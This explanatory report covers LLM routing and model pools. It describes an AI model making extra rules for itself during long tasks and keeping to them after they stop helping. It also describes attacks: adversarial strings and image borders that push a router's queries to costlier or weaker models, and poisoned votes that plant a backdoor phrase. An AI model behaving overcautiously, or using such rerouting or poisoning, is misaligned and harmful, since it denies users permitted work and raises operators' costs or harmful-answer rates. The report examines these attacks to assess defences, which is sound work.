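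OpenRouter's automatic router normally sent 96% of the questions to the cheap Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 strings made it send every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

NotDiamond was more resistant. The strings moved 15% to 21% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, partly because NotDiamond already sent 82% of questions there and had few left to move. A second test is more informative because NotDiamond, paired with a different strong model, sent it only 54% of questions at first. The strings still moved no more than 16% of the rest.

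### Copying a router from its choices

Many commercial routers, including Microsoft's, report which model answered but not the score behind the choice. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can change a router's choices without that score. The researchers sent the target router 120 ordinary queries, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and used its choices to train an imitation of it. The imitation combined several published routers with a small new one, leaving out the target if it was among the published ones. The researchers then searched for a string of up to 30 tokens that changed the imitation's choices, and appended it to new queries.

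The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of all queries that went to a strong model, including those that would have gone there anyway. The figures therefore mean little without the share for unaltered queries. These are averages over six datasets:

| Router | Unaltered queries | With the string | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, similarity ranking | 24% | 77% | +53 |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 40% | 89% | +49 |
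| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% | +39 |
| RouteLLM, fine-tuned language model | 62% | 81% | +19 |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | +23 |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | +22 |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | +7 |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | +47 |

The attack barely changed the routing of P2L, a router that predicts a ranking of models for each prompt. A stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning worked just as well, and the string from Shafran and colleagues' method backfired, lowering the strong models' share from 67% to 59%. That older method had no effect on GraphRouter, so a router's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

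The OpenRouter average combines results that differed widely by dataset. The attack raised the share of queries sent to strong models from 25% to 93% on a general routing benchmark, but only from 57% to 61% on hard user queries. On the three datasets used to build the attack, the share for unaltered queries had a standard deviation across runs that exceeded its average. On the routing benchmark, the price per token rose by a factor of 2.9 and answers became about twice as long. If output makes up most of the bill, each query cost roughly six times as much.

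The evidence for GPT-5's Auto mode, which chooses between a quick answer and a slower reasoned one, is indirect because the website does not show the choice. Tang and colleagues reused the OpenRouter string on 50 questions. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers to the altered questions in 32 of 50 cases (64%). A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 15. A classifier that separates reasoned answers from quick ones by their wording also gave the altered questions a higher average score, 0.69 against 0.41. Both results could mean that the string changed the mode, or only that it made the same model write more fully. In one example, the reported thinking time rose from zero to 51 seconds, which is stronger evidence of a change of mode.

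### Sending queries to the weak model

Pushing queries down to the weak model is harder than pushing them up to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues tried both directions on the RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. For each direction, the table gives the share of GSM8K queries originally routed to one model that switched to the other.

| Router | Up, attacker sees scores | Up, no knowledge | Down, attacker sees scores | Down, no knowledge |
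|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| BERT classifier | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

The downward attack had the largest effect on the matrix factorisation router. The platform's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 38% to 15%, about what the weak model scored alone.

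When the router was a fine-tuned language model, the attack backfired on the other two benchmarks. Strings meant to send queries to the weak model cut that model's share of queries from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU and to 42.9% on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strange text makes a query look more complex, whatever the attacker intends. Shafran and colleagues had seen the same reversal in a smaller test of this router, where strings meant to send queries to the weak model moved at most 5% of queries to it and between 21% and 55% to the strong one.

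These results also undercut Lin and colleagues' conclusion that similarity ranking, which has no trained parameters of its own, best resists added text. In their tests, generic openings rerouted 30% of simple queries on that router and 69% on the fine-tuned language model. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to maths problems, the figures were 79% for similarity ranking and 41% for the language model. Different questions and thresholds may explain the reversal, so companies have reason to test routers on their own traffic instead of choosing a design by its reputation.

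### Poisoned votes

Lin and colleagues also attacked routers before deployment. RouteLLM's votes come from Chatbot Arena, where an attacker could submit simple prompts containing a rare phrase and always vote for the strong model. A router trained on those votes would learn to link the phrase with the strong model, and the attacker could later use the phrase as a backdoor.

The researchers simulated this by adding a phrase to 10% of the simple queries in the training data and relabelling those queries to favour the strong model. After training, adding the phrase to test queries sent 98% of them to the strong model when the router was a fine-tuned language model, and 86% when it used matrix factorisation. The phrase had no effect on the similarity-ranking router, and a longer phrase sent only 1.3% of queries to the strong model. None of the later papers contradicts this part of the case for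 similarity ranking.

A routine accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor, because the matrix factorisation router lost only 0.2% of its accuracy on clean queries. But the poisoning would take some effort. If simple queries made up half of a set of 80,000 contests like RouteLLM's, poisoning a tenth of them would take about 4,000 votes, all containing the same odd phrase. Someone looking for phrases that recur with suspiciously one-sided votes might well find this one.

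### Images that lower a cascade's confidence

An image can affect which model a cascade chooses, because the weak model processes the image and answers first. If the platform judges that answer by the weak model's confidence, an attacker can try to lower that confidence without making the question harder for the strong model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, did this with a patterned border. They shrink the original picture slightly and put the border around it, so the content stays visible. They adjust the border's pixels until the weak model's probabilities flatten but its preferred answers stay in the same order. They calculate the target probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

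Suppose the weak model assigns probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to three possible answers. With T = 3, these become 58%, 26% and 16%. The first answer is still the most likely, but a cascade that requires at least 70% confidence now calls the strong model.

The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or how the cascade measures confidence. Liu and colleagues tested three measures: the probability of the chosen answer, the average probability across the whole response, and the agreement between repeated answers. The border lowered all three, and in most settings almost every image went to the strong model. On one benchmark, a small Gemma model's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Blurring the images had almost no effect on routing, and adding an instruction to the question had a moderate effect.

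The attacker also got better answers. In a Gemma cascade that normally passed 10% of questions to its more expensive model, accuracy on a general image benchmark rose from 74% to 90%. If the two models cost 1 and 10 units per request, passing on every question would raise the operator's average cost from 2 units per request to 11.

Compressing the image, adding noise or reducing its colours did not restore normal routing, though compression helped most. However, the attacker needs the output scores of the weak model or a closely related one to design the border, and anyone can get these if the model is free to download. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions, which give a much cleaner measure of confidence than long written answers.

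### Filters and rewriting

Since the strings found by search are gibberish, one defence is to block unnatural text. A standard measure of unnaturalness is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts each successive word poorly. With a perplexity threshold of 55, Shafran and colleagues caught 97% of altered maths queries aimed at the similarity ranking router and flagged 3% of unaltered ones.

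They then changed the attack to favour natural-looking strings as well as high scores. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the new strings in the case they examined. These strings were weaker in most settings, but they still moved at least half of the weak model's queries on every router and benchmark. Generic openings in normal English are even harder to filter this way. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter detected none of them.

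A platform could also have a language model rephrase each query, which would probably remove the gibberish. Shafran and colleagues did not test this, and they doubt it is practical. It adds a model call to every request, and the final model may answer a rephrased question less well. The platform could avoid the second problem by having the router score the rephrased text and then sending the original to the final model, but it would still need the extra call.

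Cruder changes do little. When Tang and colleagues inserted spaces into their own string, the strong models' share fell by no more than 10 percentage points, and in one case it rose slightly. A real platform could not place the spaces so precisely, because it would not know where the string began. Letting several routers vote does not help either. When Zhang and colleagues took a majority decision from all four RouteLLM routers, at least 99% of attacks on simple queries still succeeded.

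### A detector trained on the attacks

RerouteGuard, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, compares each new request with four benign queries from its training data. For each pair, a small neural network predicts whether the two texts are of the same kind. If more than half of the comparisons suggest an attack, the detector blocks the request before it reaches the router. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

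The detector was almost perfect in the main tests. It cut the success of all three attack methods to zero on simple open-ended questions. Two existing guardrails from Meta did badly on the same task. Prompt Guard flagged nearly every legitimate query, and Llama Guard did about as well as chance, which is unsurprising because it is designed to detect harmful content.

The researchers also tested RerouteGuard against adaptive attacks, which are revised to get past a particular defence. An attacker who could see the scores of both the router and the detector never succeeded. One with full knowledge of both succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% when there was no detector. RerouteGuard did much better than the perplexity filter, though the researchers report only one setting for the balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector. They did not adapt the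 readable openings, reasoning that this method uses no feedback, but a real attacker would learn from a blocked request that the wording had failed.

The test strings were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training strings. Strings from a method not used in training, such as the one in *Route to Rome Attack*, would be a harder test. The detector also processes at most 256 tokens at a time, so a platform with long requests would have to split them and run the detector on each piece, which creates more chances of a false alarm.

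### A million requests a day

Half of the queries in RerouteGuard's test sets were attacks, a far higher share than in normal traffic. The paper reports an average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose a platform receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. At a 2.5% rate, RerouteGuard would flag about 25,000 legitimate requests, so even if it caught every attack, only about one alarm in 250 would be real. At 4%, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 400 would be real.

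Blocking flagged requests would make no sense here, because the company would turn away 25,000 honest requests to save 0.02% of its bill. If each rerouted request costs an extra 9 units, 100 of them add 900 units to a daily bill of about 3.7 million. The company could instead send flagged requests to the weak model, but honest users with hard questions would get worse answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of complex queries, the ones most likely to need the strong model.

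Alarms are more useful when the company counts them by user. At a false positive rate of 2.5%, an honest user who sends 40 requests can expect one false alarm, while an attacker who sends 40 altered requests may set off 40. The difference is less clear if false alarms cluster on users whose normal requests look unusual, such as people who paste in computer logs.

Per-user limits can work without a detector. Shafran and colleagues suggest monitoring how often each user's queries reach the strong model and adjusting that user's threshold to keep the share steady. If each user can send at most half of their requests to the strong model, an attacker can raise the average cost of their own requests to 5.5 units but not to 10, whatever text they add. The limit would also affect honest users with unusually hard questions, and an attacker could escape it by opening new accounts. That is easier on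 a public website than inside a company, where accounts belong to employees. The gateway would also need to identify each user, which it can't do from a credential that identifies only the application.

### Routing without the user's text

Elbakoury and colleagues propose choosing the model using information the user cannot write: the task type the application declares, the customer's account tier and fixed safety rules. In the shop, the chat application would label every message as customer service, and the gateway would send them all to the model chosen for that job. The gateway would not use a message's text to choose the model, so added text could not change the choice.

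The proposal comes without a test, and it gives up the ability to tell an easy refund question from a hard one. That loss may be small. In LLMRouterBench, using the best single model for each dataset scored slightly higher than the best learned router, although the models were picked using the test results. A company could run a similar comparison by measuring each model on a sample from each application.

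The label has to come from the application's own server, because a user who can edit it can reroute requests without a specially crafted prompt. Fixed labels also cannot protect a cascade, which checks a first answer to the user's input before deciding whether to call the strong model. A company that keeps a cascade would still need to limit how often each user can trigger that second call.

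## When the models in a pool differ in safety

The models in one pool can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. The platform's overall rate of harmful answers depends on each model's rate and on how the router divides harmful requests among them, so it can rise even if no model has changed.

### A weighted sum

Let wᵢ be the share of harmful requests that go to model i, and rᵢ the share of those requests that the model answers harmfully. For a pool of n models, the platform's rate R is:

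*R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ*

Zhang and colleagues measured all of these quantities for a pool of two models. They gave GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B the same 250 harmful test prompts (50 questions in five versions each) and used a classifier to judge the replies. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%, so an even split should give a harmful-answer rate of 0.5 × 10.4% + 0.5 × 76% = 43.2%. The researchers measured 42.8% with the matrix factorisation router set to split the prompts evenly.

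They then used a rerouting attack to push harmful prompts towards Mixtral, whose share rose to 96.2%. The formula predicts 0.038 × 10.4% + 0.962 × 76% = 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The prediction was less exact for the other three routers, but never off by more than four points:

| Router | Measured, even split | Sent to Mixtral under the most effective attack | Predicted | Measured |
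|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 96.2% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Similarity ranking | 45.2% | 72.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 61.4% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 67.0% | 54.4% | 50.8% |

With two models, an attack raises the rate of harmful answers by the extra share of harmful requests sent to the less safe model, multiplied by the gap between the two models' rates. For matrix factorisation, that is 0.462 × 65.6 = 30.3 percentage points. If both models had the same rate, the attack would not make harmful answers more common. But making the strong model, GPT-4o, safer would barely help. If it had refused every prompt, the predicted rate under attack would have fallen only from 73.5% to 73.1%.

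The models are old and the routers come from a laboratory, so the percentages don't apply to a current pool. A company would have to measure its own models' rates and use those in the formula.

### Which harmful requests go where

The predictions use each model's rate on all 250 prompts, although the router sent each model only some of them. This works if the router's choice doesn't depend on how vulnerable the models are to a particular prompt.

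Without that assumption, an even split could produce very different results. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 190 of the prompts and GPT-4o to 26. Suppose those 26 were all among the 190. The platform's rate of harmful answers would fall to 26% if the router sent Mixtral as many as possible of the prompts that both models or neither would answer harmfully. If it instead sent Mixtral only prompts that Mixtral alone would answer harmfully, the rate would rise to 60.4%. The four routers' rates were between 40.4% and 45.2%, so their choices seem to have depended little on the models' vulnerability to each prompt. The largest gap from the predicted 43.2% is seven prompts, which could be chance.

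Finding the right shares is a bigger practical problem. A company's dashboard shows each model's share of all traffic, but the formula uses each model's share of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues got an even split by setting each router's threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts. A company would set it using ordinary traffic. On the matrix factorisation router, the median score was 0.10 for the harmful prompts and between 0.16 and 0.26 for the three ordinary benchmarks. Even without an attack, a threshold set at the median for any of those benchmarks would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral. The BERT classifier showed the same pattern.

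The effect may be large. In the DSC tests, the matrix factorisation router sent 96% of plainly worded harmful requests to the weak model. At that share, the rates for GPT-4o and Mixtral imply that 73.4% of answers would be harmful, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from rerouting. This is only an illustration, because the DSC tests used different prompts and a different weak model.

### What an average hides

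Suppose a pool has three models that comply with 2%, 3% and 80% of the harmful requests they receive, and the platform sends them 60%, 38% and 2% of all harmful requests. The platform complies with only 3.9% of harmful requests overall, but the third model produces about 40% of the harmful answers while receiving 2% of the requests.

The average understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Each attempt has a 1.6% chance of reaching the third model and getting a harmful answer from it. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a router will often send the same text to the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that reaches the third model will need far fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system's security ultimately depends on its weakest model. That fairly describes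 the risk from a persistent attacker, while the average better describes the risk when many people each make one bad request.

A test sent through the router would probably miss the problem, because only about five of 250 harmful prompts would reach the third model. The company therefore has to test each model directly, with the same prompts and enough of them to estimate its failure rate.

The mixture also needs testing, because direct tests of the models leave out the router and any guardrails around it. If the measured rate is well above the rate predicted from the weighted sum, the router may be sending each model the prompts it handles worst, or the platform may be changing the instructions the models receive.

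The third thing to test is the least safe model that a given user can reach. A customer of the refund assistant can reach only the models in that application's permitted set, including any used for failover. An employee whose credential lets them name a model can select the least safe one on the gateway without attacking the router. Product settings can also change which models are reachable. According to Microsoft, its router uses only OpenAI models when an agent uses the platform's own agent tools, so an agent with those tools may reach fewer models than a plain chat application on the same deployment.

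### Sending sensitive requests to a more careful model

A platform can also improve safety by routing sensitive requests to the model that handles them best. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of harmful prompts and sends them to GPT-4o, while the router splits the rest evenly between GPT-4o and Mixtral. Mixtral then receives 5% of the harmful prompts, and the platform's rate falls from 43.2% to 13.7%. Routing alone could not bring it below GPT-4o's own rate of 10.4%.

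False alarms do less damage when flagged requests go to the strong model than when a guardrail blocks them. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of 100,000 legitimate requests, the strong model answers 3,000 requests that a guardrail would have refused. If 30% of requests normally go to the strong model, about 2,100 of those 3,000 would otherwise have gone to the weak one. At the earlier prices of 1 and 10 units, the false alarms add 18,900 units, or about 5%, to the bill.

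OpenAI announced routing of this kind for ChatGPT on September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. ChatGPT's router already chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its own tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The announcement gives no error rate for detecting distress.

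Users of the older GPT-4o model reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system routed each message separately, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Disclosing the model only when asked is weak disclosure, because someone who has chosen a model has little reason to ask whether another one is answering.

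OpenAI later made changes that work without switching models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the default model, which cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. A safer default model still helps when the router fails to detect that someone is in distress. OpenAI also developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones, where a message might seem harmless by itself.

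### Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

Anthropic routes in the opposite direction, sending some requests to a less capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

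Mixtral was the less safe model in the earlier example because it refused less often. Opus 4.8 is the safer choice here because it knows less that would help someone carry out a serious attack. The weighted sum misses this difference, since it counts every harmful answer equally. A fuller measure would multiply each term by hᵢ, the damage that a harmful answer from model i could do:

*expected damage per harmful request = w₁r₁h₁ + w₂r₂h₂ + … + wₙrₙhₙ*

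Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Broad filters also let the company release Fable sooner. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it estimates that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

There is some evidence that the filters were hard to defeat. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Amazon researchers found a narrower technique that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged more harmless coding and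 debugging requests.

### False positives and lost capability

Anthropic chose to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch, the weaker model answered. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic expected some legitimate science and security work to go to Opus 4.8 as well, and Fable cost twice as much as the Opus models.

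Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions instead of harmless requests and includes requests that the filter was right to catch, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over very different customers. A retailer might hardly notice the filter, but a biology laboratory could not have used Fable for most of its work, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

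In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. By then, these fallbacks went to Opus 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

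A looser filter would also block fewer requests, so these figures alone do not show that the classifiers became more accurate. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. A company could check the trade-off for its own work by testing each version on harmless prompts from its staff and on prompts that the filter is supposed to catch.

### Hidden limits

At launch, Anthropic handled certain requests about developing advanced language models differently. When Fable detected one, it still answered, but with hidden interventions that made the model less effective. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Some also worried that academic researchers could no longer measure the model reliably.

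Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained, as Willison recorded, that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. Secrecy had allowed a faster launch, but anyone testing a platform would have had no way to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary bad answer. A log of model names would presumably have shown Fable 5 for these requests.

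The suspicion continued into November, when users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and again called the earlier secrecy a mistake. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, saying that during a long task Claude may make extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful.

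### Fallback on an enterprise platform

Anthropic's own applications switch models automatically, but companies that use its API have to set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, with "refusal" as the stop reason. A gateway that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a completed answer. Treating a refusal as an outage could be worse, because failover might send the request to another provider's model that has no comparable filter.

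The text that triggers a fallback may not come from the user. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Someone who can edit a document an agent reads might therefore be able to make the agent switch to a weaker model. A tester can check for this by giving an agent a harmless task that requires an ordinary biology or security document, then recording which model finishes the task.

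The filter may also vary by seller. According to the help page, the August biology update reached Anthropic's own platform first and was to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. In the meantime, a company that bought Fable from two of these sellers could have had different models answer the same request.

### One guardrail for the pool or one for each model

With Microsoft's router, the customer sets one content filter for the whole deployment, and Microsoft tells customers not to set separate filters for the models behind the router. The filter checks prompts and outputs for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and it also checks prompts for jailbreaks. Each response includes the results.

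A shared filter applies the same policy to every answer, so rerouting a request does not avoid it. It also saves the company from maintaining dozens of configurations. But it does not remove the differences between models. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers whichever model wrote them. In the GPT-4o and Mixtral pool, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 43.2% to 4.3% with an even split and from 73.5% to 7.4% under attack, so the attack would still raise the rate by 70%.

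Separate filters could remove that advantage. To get both models down to 2%, the company would need one filter that misses at most one in five of GPT-4o's harmful answers and another that misses at most about one in 38 of Mixtral's. The stricter filter would probably also block more harmless answers, so honest users whose requests went to Mixtral would get both the weaker model and more false alarms. Applying the stricter filter to the whole pool would spread those false alarms to everyone.

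The same problem arises when the danger comes from capability. A filter strict enough for Fable's biology capabilities would block harmless work on much less capable models. Anthropic treats Fable and Mythos differently even though they are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos, so a safety test has to count them as two models.

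Some filters work with only one model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a guardrail for Claude Opus 5 in which a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before a second model makes a judgement. A company that rents models normally sees only text, so it cannot build such a filter itself or move it to another provider's model. It can still apply one filter of its own to every model, in addition to whatever each provider supplies.

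An input guardrail that runs before the router cannot adjust its strictness to the model, because the router has not chosen one yet. A filter whose strictness depends on the model has to run after the router chooses, and again whenever a fallback or failover sends the request to a different model.

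## When the model behind the endpoint changes

An application reaches a platform or provider through an endpoint, a fixed web address that accepts requests in a fixed format. A different model can start answering without a change to either. The operator may have updated the pool, failover may have moved the request, the provider may have made a mistake, or a seller may be supplying a different model from the one it advertises. The application keeps running, but earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

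### A refresh of Microsoft's pool

According to Microsoft (2026), the company added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to its router in July and August 2026. It also removed five retired models: Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Chat versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3.

Customers on the default settings received the change automatically, because a default deployment routes among all supported models and Microsoft updates the current router version in place. But the router can choose a Claude model only if the customer has deployed it separately, so a customer who had not deployed Opus 4.8 gained three models instead of four.

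The router's version identifier stayed at 2025-11-18 while Microsoft added models to it. According to Microsoft's *What's new in model router*, that version launched with 18 models, had 28 by May 2026, and now has 43. Microsoft's earlier documentation said that each version had a fixed set of models and that only a newer version could add to it. A company that recorded only the router version with its test results can't tell which set of models it tested.

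A customer who chooses a subset of models gets no new models without adding them, but can still lose a model that Microsoft retires. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* is therefore only half right when it describes these customers as insulated from the refresh. Staying on an older version of the router doesn't preserve a retired model either. GPT-5 Chat was removed from the August 2025 version even though Microsoft labels that version "frozen". A customer whose subset was GPT-5.2 Chat and one other model would have been left with a single model and no failover.

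Choosing a subset of models may not keep the router's choices fixed either. Microsoft adds features as well as models to the router's current version, so the router could start sending the same prompt to a different model in the same subset.

### A stable interface and stable behaviour

Sanjeev Jagtap, who announced the refresh for Microsoft, presented automatic delivery as its main benefit, since the endpoint stays the same and customers don't have to redeploy anything. There is a good case for this, because a company that uses the router doesn't have to change its settings or code when GPT-5.2 Chat retires, as it would if it called the model directly. It also gets access to newer models without following every release.

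Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, objects that a stable interface does not guarantee stable behaviour. A new model may choose different tools, refuse different requests, use more tokens or break a required output format more often. In the refund example, the new model could return every reply in the right format and still approve refunds that the old one would have refused. A refresh can also change the platform's rate of harmful answers, because it changes both the models in the pool and the share of harmful requests each receives.

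The announcement gave no measurements of accuracy, cost or delay, and Panagiotidis lists what could change but does not measure how often it does. In the VentureBeat survey described earlier, nearly half of model replacements went badly. This offers some indirect evidence for his concern, although the companies knew about those replacements.

In practice, the two positions are fairly close. Panagiotidis wants companies to treat a refresh like any other software update, comparing it against the previous period and having a way to restrict the pool. Microsoft also advises customers to rerun a fixed set of representative requests after a refresh, even if their own code has not changed. They still disagree about the default. Automatic updates suit a company that would never get round to testing new models, but they are a poor fit for one that must approve each model before use.

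### The smallest context window

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can handle at once, measured in tokens. A router can choose any model in its pool, so a customer can rely only on the smallest context window in that pool.

Suppose an agent works on a legal file of 300,000 tokens, and the router sends 70% of such requests to models that can accept an input that long. A test that makes one call will probably pass. But if the agent needs five calls to finish the job and the router chooses a model independently for each, it has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of finishing without an error.

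InfoQ points out that the context limit changes as the pool of models changes. Adding one model with a small window lowers the length that every customer of the full pool can rely on, even if the other new models accept more text. The router's catalogue entry lists a context window of about 1.05 million tokens. Under Microsoft's rule, customers could rely on that figure only if every model in their pool accepted that much.

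A company with long documents can choose only models with large context windows, though this may exclude some of the cheapest. Its tests should include requests as long as the longest in real use, and it should send each one many times, because one success shows only that the router chose a suitable model that time.

### Failover

Failover, which is on by default in Microsoft's router, can change the model for a single request. When a model is unavailable, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one, based on the customer's chosen mode (Balanced, Cost or Quality). If the customer limits routing to a subset of models, failover is limited to that subset too, so Microsoft recommends choosing at least two.

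The fallback model may handle more work than a company expects. Datadog reported a 5% error rate for February 2026. At that rate, a platform that switched models after every error would send one request in 20 to the fallback model. If errors were independent, 64% of agent tasks with 20 model calls would include at least one switch. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer tasks would be affected, but those tasks would have more switches.

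A test run when traffic is low may never reach the fallback model. In an agent, the fallback model also has to continue a conversation already in progress, including tool results that another model requested. A model that passes when it starts a task may do worse when it takes over partway through.

### Misrouting at Anthropic

Even a company that names one model can get different behaviour if the provider makes a mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

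The first was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The average rate of misrouting was low, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some users had persistent trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

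The other two bugs affected how the model chose its next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other involved a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. This bug sometimes dropped the most likely token and could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic learned of the problem from its users. Their complaints in early August looked like normal variation, and the company began investigating only when reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since built more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

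A customer's test could easily have missed the early stage too. If the customer had sent 200 independent requests while 0.8% were being misrouted, there would have been a 20% chance that none were affected. On average, between one and two requests would have been misrouted, too few to change an overall score noticeably. Logging model names would not have helped, because every response was presumably still labeled Sonnet 4.

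Misrouting also varied by seller. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company with access to the same model through two sellers could have compared them and moved its traffic without changing the model.

### The GPT-5 switcher

OpenAI's routing fault was more visible. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, with a router that was supposed to choose among four versions of the model and an optional "thinking" mode for harder work, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the automatic switcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

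Users noticed the symptoms and complained on Reddit that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4o, according to AINews' *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 rollout issues, brings back GPT-4o for users*. That article and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) both report that Altman confirmed the fault in a Reddit question-and-answer session. He did not explain how OpenAI's engineers had found it. They may have learned of it from the complaints or from their own monitoring.

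Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the switcher chose between models and would make it clearer which one was answering. Because the repair came with this further change in behaviour, someone who tested ChatGPT during the fault and again a few days later could not have attributed the whole difference in results to the broken switcher.

### Shadow APIs

A customer of an undocumented reseller may not know which model is answering, even when the service works as the seller intended. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to well-known models using the seller's own credentials, bypass the providers' regional restrictions, and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

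The definition excludes documented routers such as OpenRouter, cloud services such as Azure OpenAI, and gateways that a company runs with its own provider keys. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether those services are honest. The researchers also tested only three of the 17 in depth, choosing popular ones that offered a wide range of models.

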